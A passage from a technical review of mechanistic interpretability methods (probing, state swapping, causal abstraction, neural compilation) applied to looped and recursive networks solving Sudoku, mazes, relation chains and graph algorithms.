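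True traps, meaning wrong fixed points that attract nearby states, exist at least in small networks. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs that adding a hypothesis to the input removed such a trap in 51 selected cases, using models trained on 4 by 4 Sudokus. At least 11 runs still ended with a wrong answer after the trap was removed.

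#### Whether the search makes gradual progress

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) is the most direct reply to Ren and Liu. It concludes that HRM gradually refines a solution while taking the puzzle's constraints into account. On Sudoku, freezing the slow module's state near the start of a run lowered cell accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while freezing it halfway through had little effect. Moving a later state to an earlier step slightly improved accuracy. Replacing the state with one from another puzzle shifted the output towards the other puzzle's given digits.

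Swapping states between puzzles shows that the state carries information specific to the puzzle, which again counts against independent guesses. The other results are averages over many puzzles, and they would look the same if the network solved each puzzle suddenly but at different steps. Later states would still be more useful on average, because more runs would have found the answer by then. These experiments therefore do not show that the network's answer to a single puzzle improves gradually.

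Timing gives some evidence of step-by-step deduction in a different kind of network. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) runs a simple solver that fills, in each round, every cell whose digit follows from basic rules, and counts the rounds each puzzle needs. Puzzles that needed more rounds also took the network longer to solve, with a correlation of 0.85. Step-by-step deduction would produce this pattern, but search could too, because puzzles that need more rounds may also take longer to search. A recursive version of the same network solved 80% of the puzzles at its first stage.

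The evidence fits a search among stable states better than independent guessing, because the networks keep correct answers, need several steps to reach them and pass close to nearly correct answers. It does not identify the rule that moves the state from one candidate to the next, so the search could include deduction, trial and error, or both.

### What agreement in behaviour cannot show

No amount of agreement can prove that a network executes a given algorithm exactly, but one confirmed disagreement disproves it. DT-Net's 98.8% rate of agreement with dead-end filling would be accurate to within about 0.06 percentage points if the 143,000 mazes were independent random draws. But that precision applies only to mazes of the same kind, and the rate did not reveal the failures that occur when the start has several neighbours.

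The quick and slow methods for computing running parity give the same answer for every string, so their final answers cannot distinguish them. The number of steps sometimes reveals a difference between procedures, as when a network produced sorted lists long before insertion sort would have finished. But two versions of breadth-first search could mark the same nodes at the same steps while one also stores each node's distance from the source. These versions would differ only in their internal states. Because faithful execution concerns those states, behavioural tests can refute it but cannot establish it.

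## Looking for the algorithm inside the network

Researchers examine internal states with three kinds of test, which in order of increasing strength are decoding, state swapping and causal abstraction.

Decoding means reading one of the algorithm's intermediate values from the hidden state. With the logit lens, a tester applies the network's own output layer partway through a run, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos did with sorting. A tester can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value from the hidden state. Success with either method shows that the hidden state contains the value, but not that later steps use it.

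State swapping tests whether part of a network's hidden state holds a variable of the algorithm. The tester copies that part from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient, and lets the recipient continue. If the part holds the variable, the recipient should continue as if the variable had the donor's value.

Causal abstraction extends this to a whole algorithm. The tester assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the network. Swapping any of these parts, alone or together, must then change the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding variables would change the algorithm's output.

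### One swap on a chain of relations

Suppose there are four entities, A to D, and two relations. "Next" leads from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. "Mirror" swaps A with D and B with C. The recipient's problem is to start at A and apply next, then mirror, which gives A, B, C. The donor's problem is to start at D and apply mirror, then next, which gives D, A, B.

After one relation, the recipient holds B and the donor holds A. The tester now copies the donor's state into the recipient.

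| What the network does after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the new state | C |
| Continues the donor's run | B |
| Applies the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity | D |

Neither run would give D on its own, so an answer of D is good evidence that the copied state holds the entity and that the network chooses the relation elsewhere. With 100 entities instead of four, a network that the swap had only disrupted would rarely give the predicted answer by chance.

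### Two ways to follow a chain

Liang and colleagues ran such swaps on two small looped transformers. MR-Loop follows Fan and colleagues' scheme, with input recall and one pass per input token. DR-Loop follows Kohli and colleagues' scheme, with no input recall and a random number of passes. Liang and colleagues trained both networks only on final answers, with inputs of at most 12 tokens (a starting entity and 11 relations). Each relation mapped different entities to different entities, so no two chains could merge.

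MR-Loop keeps the current entity at a marker at the end of the input, where the output layer reads the answer. On each pass, attention from the marker moves to the next relation, and the network applies that relation to the stored entity. On 15-token inputs, the logit lens showed the correct entity at the marker throughout the run, but almost never at the relation tokens.

Swapping states confirmed this division of roles on inputs of 20 tokens. When the researchers replaced the recipient's state at the marker with a donor's, the network applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity in 100% of cases at hop 5, 93.8% at hop 11 and 95.2% at hop 14. It never gave the recipient's original entity. When they gave a relation token the state it would normally have later in the same run, the network skipped that relation and applied the next one in 54 of 58 cases.

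DR-Loop instead moves the entity along the input, by one or two positions per pass. The result of the first relation appears at the first relation's token, the next result at the next token, and so on. On 14-hop chains, the average probability of the right entity peaked at 0.95 or higher for each hop up to 11, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for hops 12 and 13.

The researchers tested DR-Loop using donors with a different starting entity but the same relations. Replacing the state at position 5 with the donor's for the rest of the run produced the donor's final answer in 73.4% of cases. Without a swap, the network answered 85.9% of these problems correctly. A swap at position 12, beyond the training range, produced the predicted next entity in 56% of cases.

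A control shows that these states hold more than the entity. Swapping in states from a donor that had reached the same entity by a different route lowered the probability of the right next entity from 0.745 to 0.344, though the swap should have changed nothing if the states held only the entity.

The comparison does not show why the two networks learned different mechanisms. Besides recall and the choice of passes, they differ in normalisation, how they treat padding, where they read the answer and how training introduces longer chains.

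### A cue that controls which relation comes next

If MR-Loop skips a relation whose state comes from later in the run, the state of a relation that is due must differ from the state of one that the network has already used. Liang and colleagues measured this difference by taking each relation's state when it was due and subtracting its state two passes later. They averaged the differences over positions 5 to 11, all within the training range, to get a cue that they could add to any relation's state.

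They then tested the cue at hop 14 on inputs of 20 tokens.

| State of relation 14 when it is due | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8% |
| Already used | 9.4% |
| Already used, plus the cue | 93.8% |
| Already used, plus a random vector of the same size | 9.4% |

At hop 17, adding the cue raised accuracy from 9.4% to 85.9%, slightly above the unchanged network's 81.2%. This is the study's best evidence that MR-Loop reuses one procedure beyond its training range, because a vector measured at early positions also controlled later ones. The researchers measured and tested the cue on the same 64 chains, so testing it on new chains would make the evidence stronger.

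The cue seems to advance through attention between neighbouring relation tokens. Blocking this attention beyond position 11 lowered average accuracy over the next eight passes from 84.0% to 0.6%.

DR-Loop has a similar distinction between fresh and aged entities. Five passes after an entity appeared, the logit lens still read it correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the network could hardly use it for the next step. When the researchers copied the entity to a later position, the average probability of the predicted next entity peaked at 0.650 for a fresh copy and 0.038 for an aged one. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states raised the probability for the aged copy to 0.698.

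Three more MR-Loop networks, trained on different tasks or settings, also kept a running value at the marker and used this kind of cue. In one of them, the test showed that the cue redirected attention, but not that it restored the next step. Two more DR-Loop networks, both trained on chains of relations, also distinguished fresh from aged entities. With only one network per setting, the study can't show how often training produces either mechanism.

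### Why long runs fail

MR-Loop's final answers were right for 100% of 12-token inputs, 70.3% of 20-token inputs and 1.6% of 30-token inputs. The number of steps cannot be the only cause of this decline, because in a separate sample of 30-token inputs the first error came at about the eighth hop on average, well within the range of hops covered in training.

To find the cause, Liang and colleagues compared 20-token inputs with 30-token inputs that began with the same 20 tokens. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the shared relation tokens had the same states in both runs. Only the marker at the end could attend to the ten extra relations. On hops 12 to 19, the longer runs got 5.5% of steps right. Replacing the marker's state with the one from the shorter run just before each step raised this to 83.6%, close to the shorter run's 84.0%. The extra relations had therefore corrupted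 the marker's state long before the network needed to apply them.

The cue also weakens at later positions. The measured gap between due and used relations stayed near 28 up to position 15, then fell to 16.1 at position 21 and 9.1 at position 23.

Neither network reliably corrects its mistakes. All 64 of MR-Loop's 30-token runs in the separate sample went wrong. The right entity reappeared later in 22 of them, but none stayed right to the end. MR-Loop overwrites its only copy of the current entity, so it has no earlier value to return to. DR-Loop keeps earlier entities, but they degrade. Its average confidence in the right entity fell from 0.982 at hop 5 to 0.713 at hop 16. On 19-hop chains, accuracy was 41% at the best number of passes and 23% at 30 passes.

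### Right answers without the intended states

The same researchers trained both designs to repeat s ← (s × x + 1) mod M, where each input token supplies a new x. With M = 50, MR-Loop generalised to longer inputs, but the logit lens rarely showed the correct intermediate values before the last few steps.

The arithmetic allows this. If x is 25 and M is 50, the next state is 26 for every odd s and 1 for every even s, so a network that will apply this multiplier needs to compute only whether s is odd. If M is prime and the multipliers are non-zero, different states stay different, so the network can't discard such information. MR-Loop generalised for all five composite values of M tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. The intermediate values were much easier to decode for that prime.

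Liang and colleagues conclude that a network can generalise to longer inputs without executing the algorithm step by step. Their decoding results support this but don't prove that the exact values were absent, because the network could store a value in a form that its output layer can't read.

### Shortcuts to automata

A network can also skip the intended steps when the task discards no information. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary transformers on finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states in which the current state and the input symbol determine the next state. They defined a shortcut as a way of computing all the states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the input length. This definition restricts only depth, so a shortcut can be correct at every length.

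One kind of shortcut combines the symbols' effects before computing any state, as the quick method for running parity does. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can handle every finite automaton this way, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Tracking the order of five objects is one exception, unless two classes of circuits that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

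Parity needs only one layer in principle. Attention adds up the ones, and the rest of the layer converts the total to odd or even. But the network has to learn that conversion for each total. About 96% of random 100-bit strings have between 40 and 60 ones, so training provides almost no examples of a total such as 80.

The experiments fit this account. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new strings of 100 symbols. On parity, accuracy fell for strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training, and dropped sharply for longer strings. A recurrent network stayed perfect in both tests, as did a transformer that learned to write out each state and attend mainly to recent ones. The failures suggest that the model was counting 1s but do not prove it, and Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple models.

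Looped transformers can also take shortcuts by performing several steps of the algorithm in one pass. A tester should therefore look for totals and combined effects as well as the algorithm's states.

### Readable information that may go unused

Probes can overstate how much a network uses a variable. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on HRM's hidden states. On Sudoku, the probes detected row, column and box violations with about 88% accuracy. (Such a figure needs a baseline, because if 85% of cells had no violation, always answering "no" would score 85%.)

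They then removed the part of the hidden state that each probe relied on, replacing the state z with z − (z·w)w, where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Removing these directions changed HRM's answers no more than removing random ones. The network may not use the information there, or it may hold other copies, so the result shows only that these particular directions are not essential.

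On mazes, probes read information about the whole path almost equally well from HRM's fast and slow modules. Replacing a module's state with its state from another maze revealed a difference that probing alone would not have shown. Replacing the fast module's state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, while replacing the slow module's state had little effect until the last step.

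Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a few active features from a list of thousands. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of HRM trained with longer gradients, each deletion lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the hidden state. But an autoencoder reconstructs the state imperfectly even when no features are deleted, and this error, present in both tests, could explain much of why the drops were so similar. The most active features also aren't necessarily the most important.

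### Matching many algorithms to one network

Causal abstraction avoids some of these problems because it tests what each part does. But the variables of an algorithm rarely correspond to single units in a network, so the tester needs an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. The tester swaps the numbers for one variable between two runs, converts the result back to a hidden state and lets the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Testers usually train the map to maximize this accuracy.

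*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, it can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The conditions are fairly mild, and the main one is that different inputs always leave different hidden states. The hidden state then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network doesn't. After a swap, the map can also produce a hidden state that makes the network give the predicted output.

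Trained maps came close to this in practice. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. A flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. In another, a language model had to name the person receiving something in a sentence about two people. Flexible maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models of every size tested.

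The maps for language models failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data. Testing a map on new inputs can therefore expose a false match. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe the network stores the variables linearly. On the language task, linear maps improved as the model learned, while flexible ones were nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

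This objection applies less to the swaps on MR-Loop, because Liang and colleagues did not train a map. They copied whole states at fixed positions, and their cue was a simple average, which they then tested at other positions.

Even when a network computes a simple function, several algorithms can fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

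They also started from the network, looking for parts that could do the task alone. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and networks rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. But the choice between them matters when claiming that a network faithfully executes an algorithm. Exclusive or has only four noiseless inputs, which provide few ways to tell the candidate explanations apart. An iterative algorithm allows more tests, because the same match between network and algorithm should hold at every step and on longer problems. These tests should rule out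 many accidental matches, but nobody has shown that they leave only one.

### Networks compiled from the algorithm

It helps to have a network whose procedure is already known. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote the weights of graph networks directly from breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, which they call neural compilation. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node's hidden state holds four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its parent and its own label. Attention selects the neighbour that gives the shortest route.

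They compared these networks with trained ones of a similar design. The table gives the trained networks' average accuracy on problems larger than those in training.

| Algorithm | Trained with hints | Trained without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The averages with hints include runs with somewhat different settings, which lowered the scores for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. Even so, accurate networks did not closely follow the algorithm. Their attention slightly resembled that of the compiled networks in the first steps, then diverged. They also predicted the hints well only early in a run. Across networks, accuracy was not strongly related to either measure of faithfulness.

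A trained network could run the same algorithm as a compiled network but arrange its hidden state differently, so a mismatch between the two does not by itself prove that the trained network is unfaithful to the algorithm. The standard design also uses edge lengths only to set attention and decode the answer, so Saldyt and Kambhampati had to add another route for edge lengths to let the compiled network store distances at every step. The poor hint predictions are therefore stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the differences in attention.

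They suggest that training favours algorithms that can do many operations at once, and that depth-first search is hard because it must visit nodes in order. Networks trained on a version of breadth-first search that adds one neighbour at a time still averaged 92.9%, so the length of the recorded runs does not explain the gap. But the discrete networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova learned depth-first search perfectly, and so did Mohsenvand's network without hints, so the difficulty depends on the network's design as well as the algorithm.

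When compiled weights were trained further, gradient descent sometimes moved them away from the correct solution, depending on the order of the examples.

### What a convincing case needs

To show convincingly that a network faithfully executes the intended algorithm, researchers would need to test that algorithm against specific alternatives, including shortcuts, using problems and swaps that should give different results under each. They would also need to cover every variable, including those that determine the next step and when to stop, and show that the rest of the network does not affect the result.

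The researchers would fix any map between the algorithm and the network using short problems, then test it unchanged on new and longer ones. The same procedure should succeed on a compiled network and fail on an untrained one. Swapping in a state with the same value should change nothing, while one with a different value should produce the predicted new answer. Repeating these tests with several training seeds would show whether the result is typical.

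The MR-Loop study meets several of these requirements. Its swaps produce specific new answers, as predicted, its cue works beyond the positions used to measure it, and the cue's fading helps explain why the network fails on long inputs. The study doesn't repeat the training with different seeds, test the cue on new chains, or compare the network with a compiled one.

The evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm is stronger for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks, because the researchers could check every possible transition. An ordinary looped transformer has a continuous hidden state, so researchers cannot check all of its transitions.
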